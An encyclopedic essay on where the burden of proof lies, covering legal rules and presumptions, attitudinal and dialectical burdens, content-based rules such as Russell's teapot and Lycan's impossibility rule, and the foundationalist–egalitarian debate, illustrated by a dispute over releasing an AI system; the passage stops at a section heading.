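# Does the Burden of Proof Belong to the Claim or to the Speaker and the Situation?

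## What is a burden of proof?

A burden of proof is a requirement that a party have, or give, enough support for a position. In law, it is a rule of procedure, with settled consequences for whoever fails to meet it. People also use the phrase in philosophy, science, politics and family arguments, usually by telling someone, "The burden of proof is on you." The speaker means that the other side must give reasons, and that the speaker may keep their own view until then. Writers on argument call a burden uneven when it is heavier on one side of a question than on the other.

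Suppose two people, A and B, disagree about whether a company's new AI system is safe to release to the public. A says it is, and B says it is not. Each tells the other to prove it. Neither has offered any evidence yet, and they now also disagree about which of them should lose if no evidence turns up.

### The burden in court

The English phrase "burden of proof" translates the Latin *onus probandi*. *Burden of Proof*, a dictionary entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, translates *onus* as a charge or burden and derives *probandi* from *probare*, which could mean to make something believable or to get it accepted, as well as to prove it. The weaker meanings suit a courtroom, where a judge must decide who ends up with the land or the money even if neither side offers anything useful. A legal system therefore needs a rule for cases that nobody has proved.

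Section 105 of India's evidence statute, as published by the India Code, places the burden of proof on the person "who would fail if no evidence at all were given on either side". Under this rule, the burden can fall on either the plaintiff or the defendant. In one lawsuit, a man sues for land that someone else occupies, claiming that the occupier's father left it to him by will. If neither side gave evidence, the occupier would keep possession, so the claimant bears the burden. In another, a creditor sues for money due on a bond, and the debtor admits the bond but alleges that it was obtained by fraud. The creditor would win if neither side gave evidence, so the debtor must prove the fraud.

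Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, describe the court in a civil case as waiting to see what the parties present rather than looking for the facts itself, and they treat the burden of proof as a way of dividing the work of presenting evidence. Lawyers have also used the term more broadly. O'Connor (2005), in *Schaffer v. Weast*, explained for the US Supreme Court that it historically covered two burdens. The burden of production falls on the party who has to come forward with evidence at a given point in the proceedings. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced. Different parties can carry the two burdens. In some US jurisdictions, according to the textbook summary *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that it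 was not self-defence.

In *Schaffer*, an administrative judge reached opposite results when the burden of persuasion moved from one side to the other. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and his parents thought the education plan their school district offered him was inadequate. They enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to pay. The judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief, and added that a district challenging a plan would bear the burden itself. Officials can also favour claimants when the evidence is evenly balanced, as the US Department of Labor did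 for people claiming benefits for black lung disease or harbour-work injuries under its "true doubt" rule, which O'Connor described in a 1994 opinion.

The standard of proof is a separate matter from the burden and sets how much support is enough. Civil courts in the common-law world usually require that a claim be more likely true than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because they treat convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. The standard also affects how often the burden of persuasion decides a case. Under the civil standard, the burden decides only ties, and O'Connor expected very few cases to end in a tie. The burden decides many more cases under the criminal standard, because jurors who think a defendant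 is only probably guilty must acquit, even if most of the evidence favors the prosecution.

Suppose that A and B take their dispute to a licensing board with the power to forbid the release. The board might refuse to open a hearing until A hands over test results, which would give A the burden of production. If the experts then split evenly over the results, whether the system is released depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. If the board leans towards A, it still has to know whether that is enough or whether it must be nearly certain. A and B could agree on any one of these points and still disagree about the other two, which is one reason why "the burden of proof is on you" so rarely ends an argument.

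Everyday argument also borrows the presumption from courts. A presumption is a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Suppose that a court presumes that posted letters arrive, and that a landlord has to prove that her tenant received a notice. Once she shows that she posted it, the court presumes that it arrived, and the tenant must produce evidence that it didn't, perhaps by showing that the postal workers were on strike. Under both the US federal rule, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, and Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, a presumption shifts only this burden of producing evidence. The risk of failing to persuade stays throughout the trial with the party who had it at the start, so if the tenant brings his evidence and the judge ends up undecided, the landlord loses.

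Some presumptions are judgments about what is probably true. Indian courts may presume any fact they think likely to have happened, given the common course of events. The India Code gives the example of a man found with stolen goods soon after the theft, whom a court may presume to be the thief or a knowing receiver unless he can account for them. Richard Whately, whose *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) still shapes the subject, used the word differently. In a passage quoted by Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, he calls a presumption "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that the position holds until someone brings sufficient reason against it, and he expressly denies that it means a preponderance of probability. The presumption of innocence is closer to Whately's sense. It would be odd for a jury to start out believing every defendant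 innocent, given how the police choose whom to arrest. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, point out that a criminal court acts as if the accused were innocent and takes no position on whether that is so.

Presumptions can also place the burden on opposite sides of the same question. Under Indian law, if someone shows that a missing man was alive within the last thirty years, the burden falls on whoever says he is dead. If someone also shows that the people who would naturally have heard from him have heard nothing for seven years, the burden shifts to whoever says he is alive.

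None of this settles who bears the burden when no court or board has charge of A and B's dispute. O'Connor relied on the idea that a plaintiff usually wants to change the present state of affairs and so should carry the risk of failing to prove the case. But both A and B can be seen as wanting a change. A wants to introduce a new system, and B wants to stop a company from doing something it is free to do unless a law forbids it, so each can cast the other as the plaintiff. According to ICAR, in debates without an institution behind them, nobody has agreed beforehand who bears the burden, so that becomes part of the debate. Scholars also disagree about how much of the legal model carries over. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends the comparison on the ground that trials and conversations share an underlying structure of challenge and reply. Dare and Kingsbury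 think that law is a special case, and that people who generalise from it see one-sided burdens where there are none.

### Having evidence and having to show it

Part of the trouble may be that "burden of proof" names two requirements even outside the law, and that these do not match the legal burdens of production and persuasion. Aijaz and colleagues call them attitudinal and dialectical burdens. A person has an attitudinal burden with respect to a proposition when they must *possess* sufficient evidence for it, and a dialectical burden when they must *provide* sufficient evidence for it as part of deliberation. They use "deliberation" for any thinking that goes into deciding what to believe or do, whether in a committee or in one person's head.

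They compare the two burdens to visa requirements. A foreigner needs a visa to be anywhere in the United States. She does not have to carry it while walking on a frozen lake in New Jersey, but she may have to show it at Newark airport. Needing the visa corresponds to the attitudinal burden, and having to show it corresponds to the dialectical one.

Attitudinal and dialectical burdens have different sources. Attitudinal burdens exist because people should think and act for adequate reasons, and every stance a person takes brings one. Believing a proposition brings such a burden, and so does treating it as a hypothesis worth exploring, or acting in a way that would have bad consequences if it were false. The standard varies with the stance, so a hypothesis worth exploring needs less support than a settled belief. Rejecting a proposition also brings a burden, since it means accepting the proposition's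 negation. Even someone who firmly maintains that nobody should have a view on the matter needs grounds for that. Dialectical burdens exist for a more practical reason. Time and attention are limited, and a discussion goes better when the right person addresses the right point. Which conversations make this burden uneven is a large, separate question.

Lawyers and philosophers often speak of discharging a burden or shifting it to an opponent. Aijaz and colleagues argue that only a dialectical burden can move like this. A person who must have good evidence for a belief still needs that evidence once she has it. Meeting this requirement also places no burden on anyone else, because it concerns how she herself may regard the proposition. The weight of the burden can change, though. A manufacturer may reasonably believe that a product is reliable because it passes the industry's test. If a rival's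 product then passes a stricter test, that test may become the benchmark, and the manufacturer will then need better support for the same belief.

A dialectical burden differs because it belongs to a stage in a discussion. In their example, a drill sergeant insists that a recruit is not in pain, and the recruit reminds the sergeant that a girder has just fallen on him. That reason is now available to both of them, and the recruit has discharged his burden, or at least lightened it. If the sergeant persists, it may be his turn to give a reason.

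They also use the example of pain to show that each burden can occur without the other. Someone convinced that he is in pain must have grounds for that conviction, and the feeling itself provides them. If nobody is deliberating about anything to which the pain is relevant, he does not need to state those grounds, so he has an attitudinal burden without a dialectical one. For the reverse case, they imagine someone who knows that he is *not* in pain but must persuade a challenger that he is, in order to show a third party how gullible the challenger is. He must support a proposition that he does not believe and so needs no grounds for believing.

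The gullibility case is the weaker of the two because it seems to aim only at persuading someone. Elsewhere in the same article, Aijaz and colleagues set aside such exchanges because their success does not depend on assessing the evidence accurately. A prosecutor is a clearer example. She must provide evidence of guilt because that is her job in the trial, whatever she privately thinks, and if she has formed no opinion about the defendant, she has no belief in his guilt to support. On this scheme, the legal burdens of production and persuasion are both dialectical. They govern what a party must present to the court and affect what anyone believes only indirectly.

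The two burdens also differ in what determines their weight. The weight of an attitudinal burden depends only on how strict the standard of proof is. For a dialectical burden, Aijaz and colleagues also count how pressing the obligation is and how hard it would be for a reasonably well-informed person to meet it. Two murder prosecutors must both prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the one with a smoking gun has an easier task than the one who alleges a poison that takes twenty years to act.

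"Prove it" can therefore express two complaints. B may mean that A has no good grounds for believing the system safe, or B may accept that A has grounds but mean that A must share them with the rest of us before the release goes ahead. Suppose A has read a file of test results that the company keeps confidential. The first complaint then fails, but the second may well succeed, because A has not shared the evidence. If A publishes the file, B may then have to find fault with the tests. A's belief still needs the support of that evidence after publication, so if the tests later prove defective, A should stop believing what they supported.

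The distinction also applies to B, though how far depends on what B means by "it is not." If B believes that the system is dangerous, B needs evidence of danger, just as A needs evidence of safety. If B merely declines to believe that it is safe, B takes on a much smaller burden. Such exchanges often become heated because B only doubts that the system is safe but A hears a claim that it is dangerous, or because B switches between the two positions.

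### Which of them must prove it?

There are three competing views of what fixes the burden of proof. On the first, it is what the claim asserts. On the second, it is the roles of the speaker and the listener. On the third, it is the purpose and stakes of the exchange.

People who assign the burden by the claim look only at what A and B assert, not at who is talking or why. An old version of this view assigns it by grammar. In a dialogue by the philosopher George Berkeley, which Dare and Kingsbury quote, one character resolves to go on believing in matter until someone gives him good reasons to stop, and the other replies that the proof should lie "on him who has the affirmative". A affirms that the system is safe and B denies it, so by this rule A must prove it. Another version assigns a higher burden to more ambitious claims. Alfino's *Burden of Proof*, a page for students of critical thinking,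 puts a higher burden on showing that there are aliens among us than on showing that antibiotics work. Applying this version means comparing how ambitious the two claims are, and A and B are likely to disagree about that too. A will say that B is predicting something extraordinary, while B will say that "safe" is the ambitious claim because it covers every user and every use.

If roles fix the burden, it depends on who did what in the conversation. The logician Charles Hamblin, as ICAR reports, put the burden on whoever makes the first move. On this view A has the burden because A spoke first, but B would have had it if B had opened by calling the system unsafe. Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, defends a broadly egalitarian view, on which whoever asserts something has to defend it when challenged. A and B have each asserted something and been challenged, so both must give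 reasons. With the words "to release", A also puts forward an action as well as a description. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, report and argue against a prevailing view that someone who recommends an option bears a burden of proof but someone who merely puts it forward does not.

Access to the evidence can also be part of a role. Indian law puts the burden of proving a fact on a person who has special knowledge of it, so a railway passenger charged with travelling without a ticket has to prove that he had one. If A works for the company and B does not, A is in something like the passenger's position. But this advantage can disappear if the other side can get the evidence too. The Schaffers argued that their school district should bear the burden because it had this advantage. O'Connor rejected the argument because the law already gave parents the right to see the school's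 records and to obtain an independent evaluation of their child. A company that opened its files and its system to outside testers could give B the same answer.

On the account that looks to purpose and stakes, who bears the burden depends on what A and B are trying to do. Dare and Kingsbury hold that an uneven burden is legitimate only where it helps an exchange achieve its aim. If A and B only want to know whether the system is safe, each should bring reasons, and neither wins by default, except in some special cases. If they are deciding whether to release it, the consequences of a mistake also matter. Dare and Kingsbury imagine a handyman who has come to clean the gutters of a two-storey house with a ladder that is too short. The owner, anxious to have the job done, offers his own ladder and says that it is safe. The owner should have to back this up. A theorist of roles would say this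 is because he made the assertion, but Dare and Kingsbury say it is because everyone involved cares more about avoiding a fall than about finding out the truth about the ladder.

The two reasons give different answers if the handyman speaks first. Suppose the owner only points at the ladder, and the handyman says, "That isn't safe." By Hamblin's rule, the handyman now has something to prove. On Dare and Kingsbury's account, the burden stays on the view that the ladder is safe to climb. Likewise, if B opens the conversation by saying that the system is not safe to release, a first-mover rule puts the burden on B, while a rule based on stakes leaves it with A as long as a mistaken release would do more harm than a mistaken delay.

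## Can the content of a claim decide who must prove it?

If the content of a claim fixed the burden of proof, A and B could work out who has to prove what from the sentence "The system is safe to release" alone. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, which variously place the burden on whoever affirms something, says that something exists, contradicts common sense, calls something impossible, or challenges an established view. Each rule gives sensible results in some cases but strange ones in others.

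The slogan "she who asserts must prove" does not settle which of these rules is right. Bodlović (2020), in *Presumptions, burdens of proof, and explanations*, points out that, taken literally, it gives both parties to a disagreement a burden, since both assert something. For just one party to have the burden, "asserts" must have a narrower meaning, and he finds three in use: speaking first, saying something controversial, and affirming rather than denying.

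### Affirming and denying

People who put the burden of proof on whoever makes the affirmative claim usually argue that nobody can prove a negative, and that it is unfair to demand the impossible. Suppose one person says there is a spider in the house and another says there isn't. The first only has to point to it. The second would have to look behind every wardrobe and under every floorboard, and the spider might move during the search. It seems reasonable to ask the first person for evidence.

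But how hard a claim is to prove does not depend on its grammar. "There is no milk in the fridge" is negative, and anyone can prove it by opening the door. "All swans are white" is affirmative, and nobody could check every swan, whereas someone who denies it needs only one black swan. Bodlović cites several scholars who think people can ordinarily prove negative claims. He also reports a compromise from the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser, in which both parties have a burden of proof and the difficulty of proving a negative means only that the one who affirms goes first.

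Another problem is that almost any claim can be reworded from affirmative to negative. If A says "The system is safe" and B replies "It is not safe", A's claim sounds affirmative and B's sounds negative. But B could say "The system is dangerous", and A could reply "It is not dangerous". If "dangerous" just means "not safe", they are having the same disagreement, yet the burden has moved from A to B.

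A defender of the rule might reply that one of the two wordings is more basic. Perhaps "safe" is the negative term, because a safe system is one with no serious way of causing harm. B would then have the burden, the opposite of what the original wording suggested. But the defender has also changed the rule, because B now has the burden for claiming that something exists, namely a way for the system to cause harm.

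### Saying that something exists

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known argument for placing the burden on people who make existence claims. In *Is There a God?* (1952), he imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it would be nonsense to conclude that nobody may doubt it. He thought religious believers make the same mistake when they challenge sceptics to disprove their doctrines. The journalist Christopher Hitchens offered a broader rule in *God Is Not Great* (2007), now called Hitchens's razor, that people need no evidence to dismiss a claim made without evidence.

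Russell was right that a claim gains no support from our inability to refute it. It is less clear that people can deny the claim without support. Most of us are sure that there is no teapot, and we have grounds for being sure. The philosopher of religion Alvin Plantinga pointed out in a 2014 interview with *The New York Times* that a teapot could be out there only if some country with a space programme had launched it, which is very unlikely. On this view, people who deny that the teapot exists have a burden of proof and meet it easily.

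The word "dismiss" in Hitchens's razor can mean either declining to believe a claim or denying it. Someone who denies that there is a teapot is also making a claim, and if they offer no evidence, others can use the razor to dismiss that claim.

Philosophers who defend a "presumption of atheism" disagree about how much it covers. According to Bodlović, Michael Scriven (1966) and Antony Flew (1972) both place the burden of proof only on the theist. In *The Presumption of Atheism*, Flew used "atheist" for anyone who does not believe in God, including people with no opinion, and compared his presumption to the presumption of innocence. Flew's presumption sets the starting point of a debate, and it favours the undecided as much as those who deny that God exists. Scriven went further in *Primary Philosophy*, arguing that if there is no evidence for God, people should believe that there is no God,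 just as adults believe that there is no Santa Claus.

Plantinga replied to Scriven in *Reason and Belief in God* (1983) by rewording the question. The claim that there is at least one human being whom God did not create is also an existence claim. If nobody has evidence for it, then by Scriven's rule people should believe that God created every human being. If nobody has evidence for God either, then by the same rule they should also believe that there is no God.

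Scriven's comparison with Santa Claus still has some force, because if Santa existed, parents would find presents they had not bought. A lack of evidence counts against a claim when we would expect evidence if the claim were true. But that principle applies to all kinds of claims, so it puts no special burden on existence claims.

Some existence claims need no defence in practice. Suppose a scalpel falls on the floor of an operating theatre and a nurse says there are bacteria on it. Nobody would ask the nurse for proof. A surgeon who wanted to use the scalpel would have to show that someone had sterilised it, even though the surgeon is the one denying that the bacteria exist.

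### Contradicting common sense

The nurse's claim needs no defence because everyone in the room already accepts that floors have bacteria on them. Some philosophers have made such acceptance the basis of a general rule. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher of common sense, held that agreement across nations and ages, among the learned and the unlearned, has great authority unless someone can show that an equally universal prejudice explains the agreement. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm wrote in 1976 that any philosophical theory inconsistent with common sense is "prima facie suspect", and put the burden of proof on whoever accepts such a theory. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, quotes Chisholm as an example of how philosophers privilege some claims over others.

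The rule works best against someone who argues that nobody can know whether there is a physical world. That argument needs premises, such as the claim that a person knows something only if they can rule out every way of being wrong. Most people are more confident that they have hands than that this premise is true. Reid added that a sceptic who trusts reason but distrusts the senses has no basis for the preference, since people get both from the same source. René Descartes seems to have accepted that a doubter should support the doubt. As ICAR notes, when he set out to doubt everything he had believed, he offered the hypothesis that a powerful evil spirit might be deceiving him.

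In discussing how far common sense can count against philosophical theories, Kelly considers the objection that modern physics has overturned some of our deepest convictions about the world. According to the special theory of relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. Almost nobody would have believed this before Albert Einstein proposed it in 1905. Physicists could reply that they accepted the burden of proof and met it with experiments, so the history of physics is compatible with Chisholm's rule. But it suggests that the burden should vary with the subject, because people have a lot of experience with hands and chairs and none with objects moving at close to the speed of light.

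Common sense can also support both sides of a question. Most people think they often act freely. Many also think nobody could act freely if events before their birth had settled everything they would do. Philosophers who disagree about free will can each claim that the other contradicts common sense.

### Calling something impossible

In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof*, William Lycan (2003) proposed another way of assigning the burden in the free will debate. Determinism is the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists think that nobody acts freely if determinism is true, while compatibilists think that people still could. Lycan begins with the common opinion that the burden is on compatibilists to show how freedom and determinism could go together, ideally by analysing free action in terms that determinism clearly permits.

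Lycan thinks this is backwards. Incompatibilists say that free will and determinism cannot coexist, and he holds that anyone who calls something impossible must give an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious. Compatibilists say only that the two can coexist, so compatibilism stands if the arguments against it fail.

The rule is attractive because a claim of impossibility can be harder to prove than its denial, but as with the spider, this depends on the example. A locksmith who says that no key could open a certain door has to rule out every key, while someone who disagrees needs only one that works. Goldbach's conjecture is different. It is the unproven claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematical truths do not vary with circumstances, so if an exception is possible, one exists. Saying that an exception is impossible therefore amounts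 to claiming that the conjecture is true, and saying that one is possible amounts to claiming that it is false. Either claim would need a mathematical proof.

"Possible" sounds more modest than this because people often use it to mean "possible for all anyone knows". An exception to Goldbach's conjecture is certainly possible in that sense. But compatibilists need the stronger sense, because they hold that freedom and determinism really can go together, not just that nobody has yet shown otherwise.

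Lycan's exception for obvious impossibilities makes common sense relevant again. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022) endorses his general reliance on common sense but argues that someone who also relies on it could plausibly put the burden on compatibilists. If so, Chisholm's rule and Lycan's rule assign the burden to opposite sides of the same pair of claims.

### Challenging what is established

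Richard Whately's presumption, the "pre-occupation of the ground", protects whatever is already in place. Whately compared people who forget they have this presumption to troops who could easily defend a fortress but march out and lose in the open field. In his view, when someone attacks an existing institution, its defenders should first ask the attacker for reasons. Otherwise they may offer a weak argument, and when it is refuted, observers may think the institution has been discredited too.

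There is a good practical case for this, since a society that reopened every law whenever someone objected would get little else done. Some philosophers reason similarly about research methods. Rhode quotes Timothy Williamson, who thinks philosophers would be foolish to give up a well-established method, such as the thought experiment, without serious evidence that they would do better without it.

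The burden on newcomers can also become absurdly heavy. ICAR retells a story John Stuart Mill used about the Locrians, an ancient Greek people. Anyone who proposed a new law to their assembly had to stand with a noose around his neck, and if the citizens voted against him after hearing his reasons, they tightened it at once. Mill complained that people who treat the discoverers of new truths this way cannot value new truths much.

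Whately's own treatment of Christianity shows why this rule doesn't really depend on a claim's content. He thought the burden was on the apostles when they first preached. By the nineteenth century Christianity was established in England, and he placed the burden on anyone who rejected it. The burden had moved because more people had come to believe the same doctrine.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers a wider range of rules, which assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences of error. He also reaches a negative conclusion, finding that none of these rules helps in philosophy. He thinks this makes it hard to see how philosophers could resolve many of their most important disagreements.

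### Does any claim need no defence?

Even if none of these rules works in general, there might still be some propositions that a speaker doesn't have to support until someone argues against them. Dialogical foundationalists think there are. Dialogical egalitarians hold that a speaker must support or withdraw any assertion that is questioned. Suppose you remark that the sky is blue by day, and someone asks why they should believe that, without giving any reason to doubt it. An egalitarian thinks you must now support the remark or withdraw it, while a foundationalist thinks you can wait until someone argues against it.

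In *Assertions Only?*, Bronner (2013) reports that the philosopher Michael Rescorla counts Aristotle and Ludwig Wittgenstein among the foundationalists, and the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics among the egalitarians. Rescorla is an egalitarian himself, but he listed eight types of proposition that might seem to need no defence, and Rhode gives an example of each.

| Type of proposition | Example |
|---|---|
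| Report of one's own feelings | I feel happy. |
| Report of what one perceives | I see a ship. |
| Report about one's own life | I have never been to Tasmania. |
| Report of one's immediate surroundings | The armchair in front of me is burning. |
| Basic knowledge in one community | The Earth is flat. |
| Basic knowledge in every community | The sky is blue by day. |
| Basic conceptual truth | All kangaroos are animals. |
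| Basic truth of logic or mathematics | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Most of these examples are protected from challenge by something other than their content. "I have never been to Tasmania" is hard to question because the speaker is in the best position to know. If a stranger said the same thing about that person, we could reasonably ask how the stranger knew. "The Earth is flat" would go unchallenged only among people who already believed it. The conceptual and mathematical examples come closest to being protected by their content, but even they need support in some settings. For example, a student in a course on the foundations of arithmetic may have to prove that 1 − 1 = 0.

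Foundationalists argue that it would be bizarre to demand support for propositions like these in ordinary conversation, so egalitarians must be wrong to allow it. Rhode replies that this begs the question, because egalitarians deny that the demand is improper. They would answer it, perhaps by explaining that "1 − 1 = 0" means that one, less one, is none. He finds the egalitarian charge that foundationalists are dogmatic equally unconvincing, because foundationalists openly hold that a speaker may insist on certain propositions without argument.

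Rescorla has a better explanation of why the demand seems bizarre. In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, he argues that someone who questions an obvious truth owes the speaker an explanation of the challenge but doesn't have to prove the claim false.

In an example from Bodlović, Diane says that the Earth is round, and Steve, a member of the Flat Earth Society, rejects this because he thinks the scientific evidence is fabricated. Diane is unlikely to accept his reason, so it does little to persuade her that the Earth is flat, but it explains his challenge. She now knows that photographs from space will not convince him, and she might suggest that they watch a ship disappear over the horizon instead. If Steve refused to say why he disagreed, she would not know where to begin. An egalitarian can therefore agree that a bare "Prove it" from Steve would be unreasonable while still expecting Diane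 to support what she said.

Bodlović himself is more sympathetic to foundationalism. He thinks Diane starts with an advantage because so many reliable sources support her. Steve could remove that advantage by giving good reasons to distrust the evidence, even if he didn't show that the Earth is flat. Neither view would then be more plausible than the other, so Diane would have to argue for hers as well.

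### The person who never stops asking

The most common objection to egalitarianism is that it leads to an infinite regress. In an example from Bronner, Abe says it will probably rain tomorrow, and Bea asks why she should think so. He says the weatherman predicted it, and she asks why she should believe that. He says he saw the forecast on television, and she asks again. If Abe must defend every assertion Bea questions, and can do so only by asserting something else, he will never finish. Foundationalists avoid the problem by letting him stop at a proposition that needs no defence.

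Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, argues that the regress is harmless. He is an egalitarian about conversation but a foundationalist about justified belief, so he thinks a person can be justified in believing something without having an argument for it. In the terms of Aijaz and colleagues, Abe can meet his attitudinal burden even if Bea never lets him discharge his dialectical one. Rhode adds that the regress starts only if someone keeps asking, which few people do. Abe may fail to convince someone like Bea and still know that it will probably rain.

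Bronner thinks that Abe may not have to keep making assertions. If I say that my watch is broken and you ask why you should believe me, I can take it out of my pocket and show you. A watch is neither true nor false, so you cannot ask me for evidence that it is true, as you could with a statement. Bronner also discusses a story that Rescorla borrows from the pianist Charles Rosen. A man told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did play it from memory, and the man replied that Steuermann was lying. Steuermann could have answered by playing some from memory at a piano.

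This works only for claims that someone can demonstrate, and Bronner admits that it does not rule out every challenge. You could look at my watch and ask why its condition is relevant to what I said. If I explained, you could ask why the explanation was relevant, and a new regress would begin.

Foundationalists may have trouble with Bea too. Adam Leite, whom Rescorla counts as a foundationalist, developed an account of justification that he thought would deal with persistent questioners, but Perrine argues in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism* that it fails. Inusah (2020) defends a third position, infinitism, in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, and accepts that a chain of reasons can go on without end. Bea's questioning is annoying on any theory, and Abe can always stop answering. The regress objection therefore gives less support to foundationalism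 than it first appears to.

### A study of how philosophers argue

Rhode concludes that neither side has a good argument of principle, and he turns to the practical question of which position would better serve the purposes for which philosophers argue. To identify those purposes, he examined 110 articles from 22 highly regarded philosophy journals, one from each journal for every even-numbered year from 2006 to 2014. He classified the main purpose of each article using the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's seven types of dialogue. In an inquiry, people work together to prove or disprove a hypothesis. In a deliberation, they try to agree on what to do. In a persuasion dialogue, at least one person tries to get an opponent to adopt their position.

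Rhode classed 105 of the articles, or 95%, as persuasion dialogue, three as inquiries and two as deliberations. He then argues that telling someone who has questioned your premise that they have no right to ask won't persuade them, but giving them a reason might. He concludes that philosophers who want to persuade should act as egalitarians. Since critics have questioned whether intuitions and thought experiments are good evidence, he argues that philosophers who rely on them must defend them or stop using them in debate. Rhode returns to the argument at book length in *The Burden of Proof upon Metaphysical Methods* (2023).

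The 95% figure depends heavily on Rhode's judgment and on Walton's categories. Rhode classified the articles himself. He later reclassified a fifth of them and changed nothing, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would agree. Walton's "inquiry" is also a narrow category, because it requires people to cooperate and aim at a conclusion so secure that nobody will later have to retract it. Few philosophers would claim that much for an article, even if they cared only about finding the truth. Rhode deliberately disregards what authors think they are doing, so someone who argues against an opponent to test an idea could still count as trying to persuade.

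Even if the figure is right, it may not support egalitarianism as strongly as Rhode thinks. Authors seldom write only for the person who questioned their premise. Most readers of an article about free will already believe in physical objects, and they would probably stop reading if the author spent ten pages defending that belief. Rhode observes that most philosophers still use intuitions even though critics have challenged the practice. If using intuitions made their work unpersuasive to other philosophers, more of them would probably have stopped.

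Rhode's argument also concerns what helps to persuade an opponent, which may differ from what a speaker has a duty to do. Flattery might help too, but nobody has a duty to flatter. He applies his conclusion only to analytic philosophy, and he doubts that there is any burden of proof in deliberation, where people are deciding what to do.

### Obvious to whom?

Whether a claim is "obvious", "novel" or "established" depends on how it relates to what some group already accepts. ICAR defines accepted opinion as whatever a given group does not require anyone to prove. In a debate about legalising drugs, the chair will usually put the first question to someone who supports legalisation. In a group that takes it for granted that drugs should be legal, a supporter of prohibition would have to justify their position instead. Even the preference for what is established can be reversed. Among people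 who follow fashion, newness is a reason to buy something, and anyone who prefers last year's version has to explain why.

Content still has some influence, because it affects what groups accept. Nearly everyone accepts that 1 − 1 = 0, so a speaker can rely on it almost anywhere. But a group's agreement is good evidence only if its members had good reasons for it. Diane can rely on the accepted view of the Earth's shape because many independent sources support it. Other groups agree mainly because their members have been listening to each other. In a talk that *OSSA Day 3* summarises, the philosopher Frank Zenker raised this problem for Rescorla, arguing that a speaker who chooses premises because a particular community accepts them can win its agreement without getting closer to the truth.

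Suppose A works with engineers who all regard the system as safe, and B works with critics who all regard it as dangerous. Each will think the other is challenging something established. To make progress, they would have to ask how each group came to its view and whether anyone in either group had tested the system.

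## Does anyone bear the burden when the only aim is to believe what is true?

Suppose A and B set aside the release and only want to know whether the system is safe. Nobody will act on their conclusion. Several philosophers and psychologists think that in this situation neither has more to prove than the other.

Aijaz and colleagues argue from probability that the attitudinal burden is even. The system is either safe or unsafe, so the probabilities of the two claims add up to one. If a test result raises the probability that the system is safe from 0.6 to 0.7, it must lower the probability that it is unsafe from 0.4 to 0.3. Any evidence for one claim therefore counts against the other by the same amount. They conclude that neither claim can require a stricter standard than the other.

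The arithmetic alone does not quite prove this. A criminal court can accept that the probabilities of guilt and innocence add up to one and still demand near certainty before it convicts and very little before it acquits. Aijaz and colleagues also argue that questions about costs and benefits do not arise when truth is the only aim, and this rules out a lopsided standard. Unlike a criminal court, A and B have no reason to treat one mistake as worse than the other if they care only about being right, so neither belief calls for extra caution.

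### Practices with other aims

Dare and Kingsbury reach a similar conclusion by asking what different practices are for. They call practices such as science and philosophy truth-directed because their main aim is to find out what is true. If people in such a practice let one view stand by default, they hold it to a lower standard of evidence than its rivals, which usually makes them less likely to reach the truth. Dare and Kingsbury think the familiar examples of one-sided burdens come from practices with other aims.

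Formal debating is their clearest example. Under the Auckland Debating Association's guidelines, even a weak argument stands until the other team rebuts it, and adjudicators cannot penalise an error of fact or logic unless the other team points it out. These rules are a good test of which team is better at spotting errors, but they would be an odd way to find out whether the motion was true.

Dare and Kingsbury use a New Zealand case to challenge the impression that courts are more concerned with truth. Police found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, who led a campaign to reform the marijuana laws. The judge ruled the search unreasonable, refused to admit the evidence and dismissed the charge. Dare and Kingsbury argue that a court that cared mainly about truth could have admitted the marijuana and recommended proceedings against the police.

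This example is less decisive than they suggest. They accept that ethical limits can stop scientists from using some effective methods, but they don't conclude that science has stopped aiming at truth. A court could likewise aim at truth within limits set by people's rights. The standard of proof in criminal trials is better evidence for their view, since it increases wrongful acquittals in order to reduce wrongful convictions.

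Dare and Kingsbury also consider the objection that ignoring evidence sometimes helps people find the truth. In the 1970s, many orchestras began to audition musicians behind a screen so that an applicant's sex would not influence the judges. In the top five American orchestras, the proportion of women rose from 5% in 1970 to 25% in 1990, and economists attribute part of the rise to the screens. Dare and Kingsbury reply that the screen hid the same information about every applicant, whereas an uneven burden discounts evidence on only one side. They allow a few exceptions, such as tax returns and used-car sales, where an uneven burden helps bring out the facts.

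### Bacteria and ulcers

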